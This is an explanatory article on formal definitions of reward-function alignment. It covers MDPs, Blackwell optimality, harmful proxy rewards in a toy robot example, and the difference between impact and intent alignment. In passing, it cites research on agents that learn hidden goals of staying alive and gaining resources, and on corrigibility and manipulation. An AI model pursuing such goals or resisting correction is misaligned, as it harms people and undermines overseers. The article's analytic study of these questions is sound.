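# When a reward function is aligned with human interests: formal definitions, and impact versus intent

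## What is a reward function, and what would it mean for one to be aligned?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that learn to pursue a goal by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. The goal is specified by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can get into, and the agent tries to make the total of those numbers large. Designers sometimes write the rule by hand and sometimes fit it to data about which behaviour people prefer. Roughly, a reward function is aligned with human interests if an agent that becomes very good at increasing this total would also be good for the people it affects. This definition is only rough because researchers use the word "aligned" for several different properties.

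Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, uses King Midas to illustrate how what someone asks for can differ from what they want. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food, his water and his daughter did too. The human reward function, R_H, expresses what people want. The specified reward function, R, is the one the agent maximises. When R differs from R_H, R is a proxy.

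### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states and a set of actions (both finite here), a starting state s₀ and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a designer can always include more of the past in the state. Van Roy (2024) points out in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* that if the state is the entire history, any environment becomes an MDP, though a very large one.

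A policy π assigns an action to each state or, more generally, a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. The reward function assigns a number R(s) to each state. Some treatments let the reward depend on the action too, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses rewards that depend only on the state, and so will the examples here.

An agent that starts in s₀ and follows a policy passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Its discounted return is

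G = R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …

The sum begins with s₁, the first state after the start, because no action can change the starting state. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each later step's reward is multiplied by γ once more, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. A reward that arrives ten steps after the first one counts for about 35% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99.

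Discounting is useful partly because, without it, any policy that earned a steady positive reward forever would have an infinite total, and we couldn't use the totals to choose between two such policies. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes a more concrete interpretation. Suppose that at every step the agent has a 1 − γ chance of permanently entering a "death" state with no reward. Maximising the undiscounted total with this risk is equivalent to maximising the discounted return without it. The agent's expected life is then ten steps if γ = 0.9 and a hundred if γ = 0.99.

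The value of a policy at a state is the return it earns on average from there:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π]

The optimal value V_opt(s) is the highest value that any policy attains at s, and it satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V_opt(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γV_opt(s′)], where the sum runs over all next states s′

In words, the best one can do from a state is to take the action with the highest average sum of immediate reward and discounted best value afterwards. A policy is optimal from s₀ if its value there equals V_opt(s₀). Van Roy calls a policy "uniformly optimal" if it achieves the optimal value from every state, including states it would never reach by itself.

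The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that such a policy always exists in a standard MDP and needs no randomness. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* add that it needs no memory either, so one can consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. Optimal policies need not be unique, though. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Ties matter for alignment because an agent that maximises R could end up with any of the tied policies, and people may like some of them much less than others. Optimality also depends on both R and γ, so changing either can change which policy is best.

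### Three things that people call aligned

Suppose a company has trained a system and is about to switch it on, and someone asks whether it is aligned. The question could be about the reward function, about how the system will affect people once it runs, or about what the system is trying to do.

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) treats alignment as a property of the reward function, R. It defines a "verifier" as a function that takes a whole sequence of states and returns 1 if the sequence accords with human interests and 0 if it does not. A probability distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if the verifier returns 1 for a random draw with probability 1 − δ, and the paper also defines what makes R an aligned objective relative to the same verifier. In principle, almost any R can be made aligned by subtracting an enormous penalty whenever the verifier returns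 0, but people have only an intuitive notion of the verifier, and nobody knows how to write it efficiently as a computer function.

One can instead ignore R, run the policy in the environment, and score the effects with R_H, whichever reward function the designer used in training. Marklund and colleagues call this score "performance". It applies to any policy, including one that came from no reward function, such as a fixed script or a random number generator. Stanford's course page *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* describes the alignment problem as making sure that a superintelligence acts according to its human operator's intent. Despite the word "intent", this definition also belongs roughly here, because it requires the machine's conduct to match what the operator intends.

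Alignment can also be defined in terms of the machine's own aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses a definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, on which a system is intent aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The report stresses that it is not enough for the system's aims to happen to match the person's. A system that simply maximises apples does not qualify, even if the person wants apples. To qualify, a system must have something like a hypothesis about whether the person wants apples or oranges, and act on that hypothesis.

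These properties can come apart in any direction. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scenario in which researchers reward agents for completing tasks, and the agents come out of training with learned objectives such as staying alive and gaining resources. Those objectives went along with high reward during training, so nothing in the reward record gave them away. Here one could read the reward function line by line and still be wrong about the aims. In the other direction, a system with dreadful aims and no competence may do nobody any harm, and a system that sincerely tries to help may misjudge the situation and do a lot. (The names for the two sides of that contrast are impact alignment and intent alignment, and they get their own section.)

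The reward function is still a sensible place to start, since it is the part that designers can write down and study before anything runs. Under the formal definitions ahead, whether a reward function R is aligned depends on what would happen to people if an agent followed a policy that is optimal for R, and in particular a Blackwell optimal policy, which remains optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

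### The assumption that R_H exists

All of this assumes that a function R_H can represent human interests. Van Roy gives such a function for chess, which assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to every other position. It gives no separate reward for keeping the queen, because the player wants to keep it only to help win. Outside such narrow domains, he writes, specifying the function accurately is difficult and perhaps impossible, if only because there may be infinitely many states.

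A reward function that captures a person's preferences may exist even if it is hard to write down. Marklund and colleagues assume that a person could in principle specify their preferences given enough time, so the practical problem is the effort required. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly argues that reward functions are expressive enough to encode any desired behaviour, but adds that the reward may have to depend on more than the current state and that reward may be a poor format for things like social norms. "Interests" is also hard to define. *Position* (2024), a review of research on human-AI alignment, notes that a person can have an interest in stealing without being entitled to steal, and that different people's interests have to be traded off somehow.

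These doubts are serious, and we return to them later when discussing which human interests a reward function can capture. Until then, we assume that there is a single function R_H of the state that expresses what people want, with any trade-offs between them already made.

### A robot with three choices

A small example will serve from here to the end. A robot stands at the start and makes one choice.

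- **Careful** leads to the state Help, where the robot stays for ever.
- **Grab** leads to the state Windfall for one step and then to the state Harm, for ever.
- **Stop** leads to the state Off, for ever.

Nothing is random and there is nothing further to decide, so three deterministic policies cover every case that matters. Here are the human reward function and two proxies for it:

| | Help | Windfall | Harm | Off |
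|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_H | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Proxy A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy B | 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |

The start has no entry, because reward counts only from the first state after it. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the return of each choice under any reward function R is:

- Careful: R(Help) / (1 − γ)
- Grab: R(Windfall) + γR(Harm) / (1 − γ)
- Stop: R(Off) / (1 − γ)

With R_H and γ = 0.9, these formulas give 10 for Careful, 0 for Stop and −9 for Grab. Careful is best under R_H at every discount factor. Grab ties with Stop only at γ = 0, where the robot counts just the first step's reward and the harm begins one step later.

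The example also needs a baseline, which is what people would get, measured by R_H, if nobody ever switched the robot on. Marklund and colleagues build this into the MDP by adding an extra set of transition probabilities for the world without the agent. Here the baseline is 0 per step, which happens to equal the reward of Off, so a robot that chooses Stop leaves people exactly as well off as they would have been without it.

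Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to the reward in every state, doesn't change how any two policies compare. A reward of −1 is therefore bad only relative to a baseline, which here is the 0 people would otherwise have had.

Suppose a designer cannot write down R_H and has to give a very capable robot one of the two proxies. Proxy A overstates Windfall by 10 and Harm by 1. Proxy B's only error is to overstate Harm by 2.01. B is much closer to R_H by size of error, but it puts Harm 0.01 above Help, while A puts Harm level with Off. Which proxy is safer? Readers may want to settle on an answer, and on the discount factor it assumes, before the next section works it out.

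A formal definition is useful because "misaligned" can mean anything from slightly suboptimal to disastrous. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts an AI as misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Both proxies are misaligned by that test, but so is a copy of R_H with Help at 0.99 instead of 1, even though a robot that maximised the copy would choose Careful every time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), by contrast, uses "severe misalignment" for a case in which the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 per step, the lowest that any policy in that environment can get. Turner describes a factory robot whose reward function has two possible errors: one sends it to the wrong place, and the other makes it break expensive equipment, which correcting the reward function afterwards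 does not restore. Much of the theory measures distance from the best possible policy, but this does not separate harmless cases from harmful ones because, as Marklund and colleagues object, a policy can fall well short of the best and still be good for people. They call performance detrimental only when it drops below the baseline, and they add that even this is not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase has dropped below it too. A usable definition has to distinguish a robot that somehow earned people 0.5 per step, which would waste half of what Careful offers but still be worth switching on, from one that chooses Grab, which would not be.

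## What is Blackwell optimality, and why judge a reward function by it?

Which proxy is safer depends on the robot's discount factor γ. The return formulas above give 1/(1 − γ) for Careful under either proxy, 10 for Grab under Proxy A, and 1.01γ/(1 − γ) for Grab under Proxy B. The last column of the table gives Grab's return under R_H.

| γ | Careful (A and B) | Grab (A) | Grab (B) | Grab (R_H) |
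|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 4.04 | −4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 19.19 | −19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 99.99 | −99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,008.99 | −999 |

A robot that maximises Proxy A chooses Grab when γ is below 0.9 and Careful when γ is above it. With Proxy B, the robot chooses Careful up to γ = 1/1.01 (about 0.9901) and Grab beyond that. A designer who tried Proxy B at γ = 0.99 would see the robot choose Careful, which has a discounted return of 100, compared with 99.99 for Grab. With the same reward function at γ = 0.999, the robot chooses Grab, which has a return of about 1,009, compared with 1,000 for Careful.

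So we can't say whether a proxy is safe until we either fix γ or find a way to judge reward functions that doesn't depend on it. The usual way is Blackwell optimality.

### The definition and Blackwell's theorem

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. The standard definition requires this from every state, not just from s₀, but in the robot example the only choice is at the start. Under Proxy A, Careful is Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of 0.9. Under Proxy B, Grab is Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of about 0.9901.

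The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This isn't obvious, because one could imagine the best policy changing forever as γ approaches 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a textbook proof, which goes roughly as follows.

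Take a deterministic policy π. Let P_π be the matrix of its transition probabilities, and let r_π list the reward that π earns on average in the next step from each state. With the policy fixed, there is no maximum left to take in the Bellman equation, and it becomes

(I − γP_π) V^π = r_π

where I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary system of linear equations. Cramer's rule solves it by writing the value at each state as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. The value of π at any state is therefore a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.

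The difference between two policies' values at the same state is also a rational function of γ, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Under Proxy A, for example, the value of Careful minus the value of Grab is (10γ − 9)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at γ = 0.9.

There are finitely many deterministic policies and finitely many states, so there are finitely many crossing points, and the largest lies below 1. Between that point and 1, no two policies change order at any state. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is therefore optimal at all of them, so it is Blackwell optimal.

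The proof rules out endless switching, but the optimal policy can still switch many times before it settles. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any list of switching points (an even number of them, in their version), some MDP with just two policies has an optimal policy that switches at exactly those values of γ. Their plotted example switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. So seeing the same behaviour at a few increasing values of γ is not good evidence that it has settled.

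They also point out a trap that they say other researchers have fallen into. Suppose an agent picks one of three actions, after which it has no more choices:

- **X** pays 1 at once.
- **Y** pays 6 one step later, and then costs 8 a step after that.
- **Z** pays 8/3 one step later, and then costs 16/9 a step after that.

The returns of X, Y and Z are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². X is optimal up to γ = 1/4, Y is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and X is optimal again from 1/2 onwards. So X is Blackwell optimal with a threshold of 1/2. But at γ = 3/4 Z also returns 1, so an agent that solved the problem there might end up with Z, which isn't Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the "Blackwell discount factor" as the point beyond which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, which in this example is 3/4 rather than 1/2. The difference matters for alignment because, as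 with the all-zero reward function earlier, a designer can't choose which of several tied policies the agent ends up with.

### Long-run average first, then one-off gains and losses

There is a more intuitive way of seeing what Blackwell optimality rewards. When γ is close to 1, the value of a policy splits into parts:

V^π(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ → 1

Here g is the policy's long-run average reward per step, starting from s. The number h is called the bias (which has nothing to do with prejudice). It adds up how far the rewards run above or below the average before the policy settles into its long-run pattern:

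h = the limit, as γ → 1, of E[(R(s₁) − g) + γ(R(s₂) − g) + γ²(R(s₃) − g) + …]

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses the same quantity for optimal policies, calls it "relative value", and cites Blackwell's 1962 paper to show that the limit exists.

In the robot example there are no vanishing terms, so the split is exact:

| | Average g | Bias h |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (A and B) | 1 | 0 |
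| Grab (A) | 0 | 10 |
| Grab (B) | 1.01 | −1.01 |

The factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the bias stays fixed, so any difference in averages eventually outweighs the difference in bias. This happens once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds the gap in bias divided by the gap in averages. Under Proxy A, Careful is ahead by 1 on average and behind by 10 in bias, so it overtakes Grab once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 10. Under Proxy B, Grab is ahead by 0.01 on average and behind by 1.01 in bias, so it overtakes Careful once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 1.01/0.01 = 101. If we read 1 − γ as the chance that the robot stops working at each step, a robot that maximises Proxy B becomes dangerous when its expected lifetime exceeds 101 steps.

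This also explains why the proxy with the smaller errors is the worse one for a patient robot. Proxy A's error of 10 is in Windfall, which the robot visits once, so it can only affect the bias. Proxy B's error is in Harm, where the robot stays for ever, and it is just large enough to lift Harm above Help. (Proxy A gets Harm wrong as well, but Harm still comes out below Help.)

Why not simply rank policies by g, then? This criterion is called average optimality, and some work on alignment does use it, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average optimal, since a policy with a lower average must lose once γ is high enough. The converse fails. Give the robot a fourth choice, Clumsy, which leads to a state Breakage for one step and then to Help for ever. Suppose that R_H is −4 at Breakage. Compared with Careful, Clumsy costs people 5, once,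 and its return under R_H is

−4 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) − 5

Clumsy's average is 1, the same as Careful's, so both policies are average optimal. But Clumsy's bias is −5 instead of 0, so it is worse than Careful at every discount factor and isn't Blackwell optimal. Clumsy would still be average optimal if people's loss from the breakage were five million instead of 5.

*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives a medical version of the complaint. A doctor planning a course of treatment cares mainly about whether the patient survives to leave hospital, but also about the patient's condition throughout. The long-run average doesn't reflect any reward received in finite time.

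Two policies can tie on both g and h. Suppose one policy earns a single reward of 1 on the first step, while another earns it on the second. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 1, but their returns are 1 and γ, so only the policy that earns its reward sooner can be Blackwell optimal. The difference between the returns, 1 − γ, lies in the terms of the expansion that vanish as γ approaches 1. In general, one can find the Blackwell-optimal policies by comparing averages, breaking ties by bias, then by the next term of the expansion, and so on. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) presents this ordering in full and notes that the process never needs more terms than the MDP has states.

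### Why judge a reward function this way?

The main reason to use Blackwell optimality is that the judgment no longer depends on the designer's choice of γ. In some applications γ has a real meaning. In others, as Grand-Clément and Petrik observe, researchers introduce it only for technical reasons, such as guaranteeing that learning converges or reducing noise in gradient estimates. A value chosen for those reasons is unrelated to how people weigh the present against the future, and it would be odd if Proxy B counted as aligned because an engineer chose 0.99 instead of 0.999.

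Another reason is that many worries about advanced AI concern agents that plan far ahead. A Blackwell-optimal policy describes what such an agent would do if it maximised R perfectly and cared about the far future almost as much as the present. Turner also studies reward functions by how their optimal policies behave, and one chapter of his thesis examines how incentives at one discount rate carry over to another.

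But an impatient agent can be more dangerous than a patient one. Under Proxy A, the impatient robot takes the windfall and does the damage. Blackwell optimality is therefore not a worst-case test, and a reward function that passes it may still be harmful at the discount factor somebody actually uses. A more cautious designer could require good behaviour at every γ. R_H would pass that test and both proxies would fail it, which may be the right result if nobody knows how patient the agent will be. However, the test would rule out Proxy A even for a designer who is quite sure that the robot's γ will be 0.99.

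### How to find a Blackwell-optimal policy

Applying the criterion to a particular MDP requires working out which policies are Blackwell optimal. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik found two existing algorithms for this, but no available implementation of either. One treats γ as a variable and uses linear programming on power series to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The other solves three linear programs at each level of the expansion in turn.

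Their proposal is much simpler: find a number that is certainly above the Blackwell discount factor, set γ to that number, and solve the ordinary discounted problem. To find such a number, they use the fact that each crossing point is a root of a polynomial. They show that γ = 1 is a root of the same polynomial, and a theorem in number theory limits how close two different roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients can be. The last crossing must therefore be at least a certain distance from 1, which one can calculate from the number of states and the sizes of the numbers in the MDP.

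But this minimum distance can be tiny. The robot with Proxy B has five states, and multiplying its rewards by 100 makes them integers without changing which policies are optimal. With these rewards, the 2023 formula guarantees only that the threshold is below a number that starts with sixty 9s after the decimal point.

Allamigeon and colleagues have since improved on this enormously. They work with (1 − γ)/γ, which they call the interest rate and which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. They also show that it is enough to compare pairs of policies that differ in a single state, and this gives much smaller polynomials. Suppose there are n states, the rewards are integers no larger than W in size, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. Then the interest rate at the threshold is at least

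1 / (4 · W · M^(n−1) · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items (rounding the half down). For the robot with Proxy B, n = 5, W = 101, M = 1 and C = 20, so the bound is 1/8,080, which means that the threshold is at most about 0.99988. The true value is about 0.9901. A designer could therefore solve the problem once, at γ = 0.9999, and know that every more patient robot would also choose Grab.

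### Thresholds that are absurdly close to 1

No formula of this kind can give a threshold well below 1 for every MDP, because some MDPs have thresholds that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one. In a version with ten states, an agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or it can take a reward of −1 to attempt a task that requires nine successes in a row. Each success has a probability of 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If it completes the task, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

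About one attempt in a billion succeeds, so trying is worthwhile only for an agent that looks about a billion steps ahead. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep trying, but this is optimal only when γ is above a threshold within about a billionth of 1. Even a very patient agent, with γ = 0.99999, would sit still. The threshold is this extreme even though the rewards are only −1, 0 and 1. Each state added to the chain brings it about ten times closer to 1.

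If R_H is −1 in the final state, so that reaching it is bad for people, we would reject the reward function because of something that only an agent with a horizon of a billion steps would attempt. We can just as easily accept a bad reward function. If we raise the reward for Windfall in Proxy A from 10 to a billion, Careful is still Blackwell optimal, so Proxy A still looks fine, but every robot with γ below 0.999999999 now chooses Grab. However large a reward we put in a state that the agent passes through once, it will not affect the criterion's result.

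This seems to be the most serious objection to judging a reward function by its Blackwell-optimal policies alone. It wouldn't arise if people also reported the threshold above which those policies are optimal. Someone who plans to train a robot at γ = 0.99 could rely on the result if Careful is optimal from γ = 0.9, but not if it is optimal only from γ = 0.999999999. But calculating the exact threshold is harder than finding a Blackwell-optimal policy, and general bounds like the ones above can be much closer to 1 than the true threshold.

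Large thresholds also slow down many standard algorithms, whose running time grows with 1/(1 − γ). Moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 can make a problem take a hundred times longer to solve. Linear programming is less affected. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, even with their very cautious 2023 bound, it finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP's description.

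### When no Blackwell-optimal policy exists

Blackwell's proof uses finiteness twice, once for the states and once for the policies, and the theorem can fail without it. Imagine a robot that can spend any number of steps improving its tools, earning nothing, before it starts to help. If it spends n steps on its tools, it then earns 1 − 1/n per step for ever. There is no limit to n, so this MDP has infinitely many states. The return is

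γⁿ(1 − 1/n)/(1 − γ)

and a little algebra shows that n steps of preparation beat n + 1 whenever γ is below 1 − 1/n². At γ = 0.99 the best n is 10 or 11, and at γ = 0.9999 it is 100 or 101. The best n keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so every fixed n is too small for a sufficiently patient robot. Preparing for ever earns nothing at all. No policy is Blackwell optimal here.

The theorem can also fail with finitely many states if the designer doesn't know the exact transition probabilities, as is nearly always the case in practice. A robust MDP replaces the known probabilities with a set of possible ones, called an uncertainty set, and scores each policy by its worst case over that set. Several earlier papers proved that Blackwell-optimal policies exist in particular kinds of robust MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), for example, covers uncertainty sets in which the transition probabilities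 depend on a matrix of underlying factors. But Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille show that such policies don't always exist, even when the worst case for each state and action is independent of all the others.

The counterexample has a single decision between two actions. Each action has its own uncertainty set, and the boundaries of the two sets cross each other infinitely often. As γ rises, the worst case for each action moves along the boundary of that action's set, and the better action changes each time the two worst cases coincide. Blackwell ruled out this endless switching for finite MDPs, but his argument doesn't apply here because a worst case over infinitely many possible probabilities need not be a rational function of γ.

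This is probably not much cause for worry. Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that, under the same independence condition, there is always a policy that is approximately Blackwell optimal: for any margin ε > 0, its return multiplied by 1 − γ is within ε of the best possible for every γ close enough to 1. They also prove that exact Blackwell-optimal policies exist whenever the uncertainty set comes from reasonably simple functions, which includes nearly all the sets used in practice. The approximate version is weaker because multiplying by 1 − γ shrinks any fixed difference in bias to zero as γ approaches 1. They show that the policies that satisfy it are exactly the average-optimal ones, which include Clumsy in the robot example.

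If the worst case may link the different actions available in a state, there may be no Blackwell-optimal or average-optimal policy, even when the uncertainty set is a simple polyhedron. Grand-Clément and colleagues discuss the Big Match, a classic game in which a player decides at each step whether to continue or to stop and lock in the outcome. One optimal policy for the discounted game is to stop with probability 1 − γ at each step. Its worst-case average is 0 for every γ, however close to 1, whereas a player who flips a coin once at the beginning to decide whether to stop, and otherwise always continues, can guarantee an average of 1/2. In this setting, solving the discounted problem for larger and larger γ cannot show what a perfectly far-sighted agent should do.

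### Fixed discount factors and finite episodes

The more practical objection for ordinary reinforcement learning is that engineers don't train an agent at every γ close enough to 1. They fix one discount factor, often well below 1 because larger values can slow learning, or they split training into episodes of a fixed length. The robot's behaviour then depends on which side of the threshold that setting falls.

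Episode length plays much the same role as the discount factor. Suppose the robot adds up its rewards over T steps without discounting. Under Proxy A, Careful earns T and Grab earns 10, so Careful is better in any episode longer than 10 steps. Under Proxy B, Careful earns T and Grab earns 1.01(T − 1), so Grab is better in any episode longer than 101 steps. If the designer trains and tests the robot in episodes of 100 steps, a robot that maximises Proxy B perfectly will choose Careful every time, even though Grab is the Blackwell-optimal policy for Proxy B.

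## What is the difference between impact alignment and intent alignment?

Impact alignment concerns what a system does to people, and intent alignment concerns what it is trying to do. If the robot chooses Careful, people benefit whatever its reason was, but whether it was trying to help them depends on that reason. Researchers have defined each term in more than one way, and some cases, including very simple robots, count as aligned under one definition but not under another.

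### Four researchers' definitions

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what a person H wants. He meant this to describe only the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants. An aligned system could also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or accidentally build an unaligned successor. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic.

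Christiano simply called this property "alignment", which caused confusion, since other people already used the word more broadly. In late 2020 several researchers separated the two senses:

- Andrew Critch put the difference into a single verb. An intent-aligned system *tries* to do what a person or institution wants, and an impact-aligned system *succeeds*.
- Evan Hubinger called an agent impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. He called it intent aligned if the optimal policy for its "behavioural objective" is impact aligned. The behavioural objective is whatever the agent appears to be optimising, or more formally the reward function that a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour.
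- Turner called an AI impact aligned if deploying it actually makes good things happen, and intent aligned if it makes an honest effort to figure out what we want and bring it about.

Hubinger's version of intent alignment differs most from Christiano's. A robot that maximises Proxy A at γ = 0.99 and doesn't know that people exist is intent aligned by Hubinger's definition, because the optimal policy for its objective is Careful, which is good for people. It isn't intent aligned by Christiano's, because it lacks the hypothesis about what people want that Joseph Carlsmith requires in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The assistant with the apples may be intent aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Hubinger's. An observer who only ever saw it fetching apples might infer that its objective was apples, and H doesn't want an agent that is very good at getting apples.

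The definitions of impact alignment differ on whether a robot that does nothing is aligned. A robot that chooses Stop never does anything bad, so Hubinger would call it impact aligned, but it doesn't do any good either. We follow Turner and require an improvement on the baseline. For intent alignment, we follow Christiano.

### Turner's grades of impact alignment

Turner made impact alignment precise by treating the AI and a human as two players in a game. The human has a goal P, which assigns a payoff to each way the game can end. A function called pol describes how the human would act for each possible goal, so pol(P) is the best plan the human can come up with for P. Now compare two numbers:

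- V_on(P, π) is the average payoff for P if the AI is switched on and follows policy π while the human follows pol(P).
- V_off(P) is the average payoff for P if the AI stays off and the human follows pol(P).

The impact of the AI on goal P is V_on(P, π) − V_off(P). With pol held fixed, Turner distinguishes five grades. The last column applies them to the robot, with R_H as the goal and γ = 0.9. The human has nothing to do in that example, so V_off is the baseline of 0.

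| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximally impact aligned with P | V_on(P, π) is the highest that any AI policy attains | Careful (10) |
| Impact aligned with P | V_on(P, π) > V_off(P) | A coin flip between Careful and Stop (5) |
| Non-obstructive with respect to P | V_on(P, π) ≥ V_off(P) | Stop (0) |
| Impact unaligned with P | V_on(P, π) < V_off(P) | A coin flip between Stop and Grab (−4.5) |
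| Maximally impact unaligned with P | V_on(P, π) is the lowest that any AI policy attains | Grab (−9) |

The grades overlap, and not always in the way one would expect. The three in the middle compare the AI with its absence, while the two at the ends compare it with other things the same AI could have done. If Grab were the least bad option available to the robot, it would be maximally impact aligned and impact unaligned at the same time. (And where the AI cannot affect people at all, every policy is both maximally aligned and maximally unaligned.)

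Non-obstruction becomes more interesting when we don't know which goal the human has. Turner calls an AI non-obstructive with respect to a whole set of goals S if

V_on(P, π) ≥ V_off(P) for every P in S

perhaps with a small allowance for trivial losses. In his example, the game can end in donuts, dogs or pancakes. The human alone can get donuts or dogs but not pancakes. An AI that always steers towards pancakes is a gift to someone who likes pancakes best, and it obstructs everybody who would rather have had a dog. The AI has one policy, which can't depend on a goal that it doesn't know, but the human's policy does depend on the goal. So an AI can be good for many possible goals at once by leaving the human in control. It could, for example, hand over a lot of money and shut itself down.

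Turner used this to explain why people want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that the systems let us correct them and don't manipulate us. He argues that we want corrigibility mainly because we can't write down our goal and would like an AI that doesn't ruin things if we get it wrong. But a corrigible AI can still be neither impact aligned nor intent aligned. His example is an AI that hurts one randomly chosen person every day and never resists being switched off.

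None of these grades depends on what the AI wants or believes. They compare what happens with the world where the AI stays off, so accidents can change an AI's grade. A friendly AI counts as obstructive if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through an absurd chain of events. An AI that kills everyone does not count as obstructive if a different AI was about to do so anyway. Turner accepts both results because he is measuring effects.

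### A mathematical model of trying to help

What would the corresponding mathematics look like for intent? The most common approach is to describe a well-meaning agent as one that doesn't know R_H but maximises its best estimate of it. Suppose the agent considers several candidates R₁, R₂, …, and gives them probabilities b₁, b₂, …. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

b₁G₁(π) + b₂G₂(π) + …

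where Gᵢ(π) is the average return of π under Rᵢ. This agent meets Carlsmith's condition, since it has hypotheses about what people want and acts on them.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and others call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn from what the human does. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) express the robot's task as maximising the human's expected utility, with a hidden variable representing the human's values.

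An agent like this can mean well and still do a lot of damage. Let our robot give probability p to the idea that Harm is worth +2 to people, and probability 1 − p to the truth, which is −1. It is right about everything else. Its estimate of the reward at Harm is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Careful gives 1 per step forever, so a sufficiently patient robot chooses Grab if 3p − 1 > 1, or p > 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the long-run averages are equal, but Careful is better because Grab loses a step in Windfall. That lost step matters more to a less patient robot, for which the threshold is (1 + 1/γ)/3, or about 0.70 at γ = 0.9.

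With p = 0.9, the patient robot expects to give people 1.7 per step but gives them −1, even though it is trying to do what they want throughout.

The obvious remedy is to ask. Suppose the robot has another option, Ask, which costs one step with no reward and always produces a truthful answer, after which the robot chooses between Careful and Grab. The return that it expects from asking is

[(1 − p)γ + 2pγ²] / (1 − γ)

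At γ = 0.99, asking beats both alternatives whenever p is between about 1% and 99%. So the robot with p = 0.9 asks, learns that Harm is bad, and chooses Careful. Agents that are uncertain about what people want have this advantage over agents that maximise a fixed proxy, such as a robot with Proxy B, which would have no use for the answer.

But a robot that is more than about 99% sure goes ahead without asking, and one with p = 1 would learn nothing from the answer. Real people also give bad answers. Carey and Everitt review earlier work showing that a robot in an assistance game has an incentive to follow instructions if the human gives optimal ones, but may ignore them if the human is less rational or the robot started with an inaccurate prior. The instructions are most needed when the prior is inaccurate.

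### What does the robot intend?

Some researchers have also tried to define intention in terms of cause and effect. Carey and Everitt cite one such account, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018). Very roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome gives it a reason to act, meaning that if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway, the agent could have done just as well by acting differently.

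We can apply this test to an impatient robot that maximises Proxy A at γ = 0.8. It chooses Grab, which returns 10. If the robot were guaranteed the reward of 10 from Windfall on the first step whatever it did, Careful would return 14 and the robot would switch, so it intends Windfall. If instead the world were guaranteed to be in Harm from the second step onwards, Careful would return only 1 and the robot would still choose Grab, so it foresees Harm without intending it.

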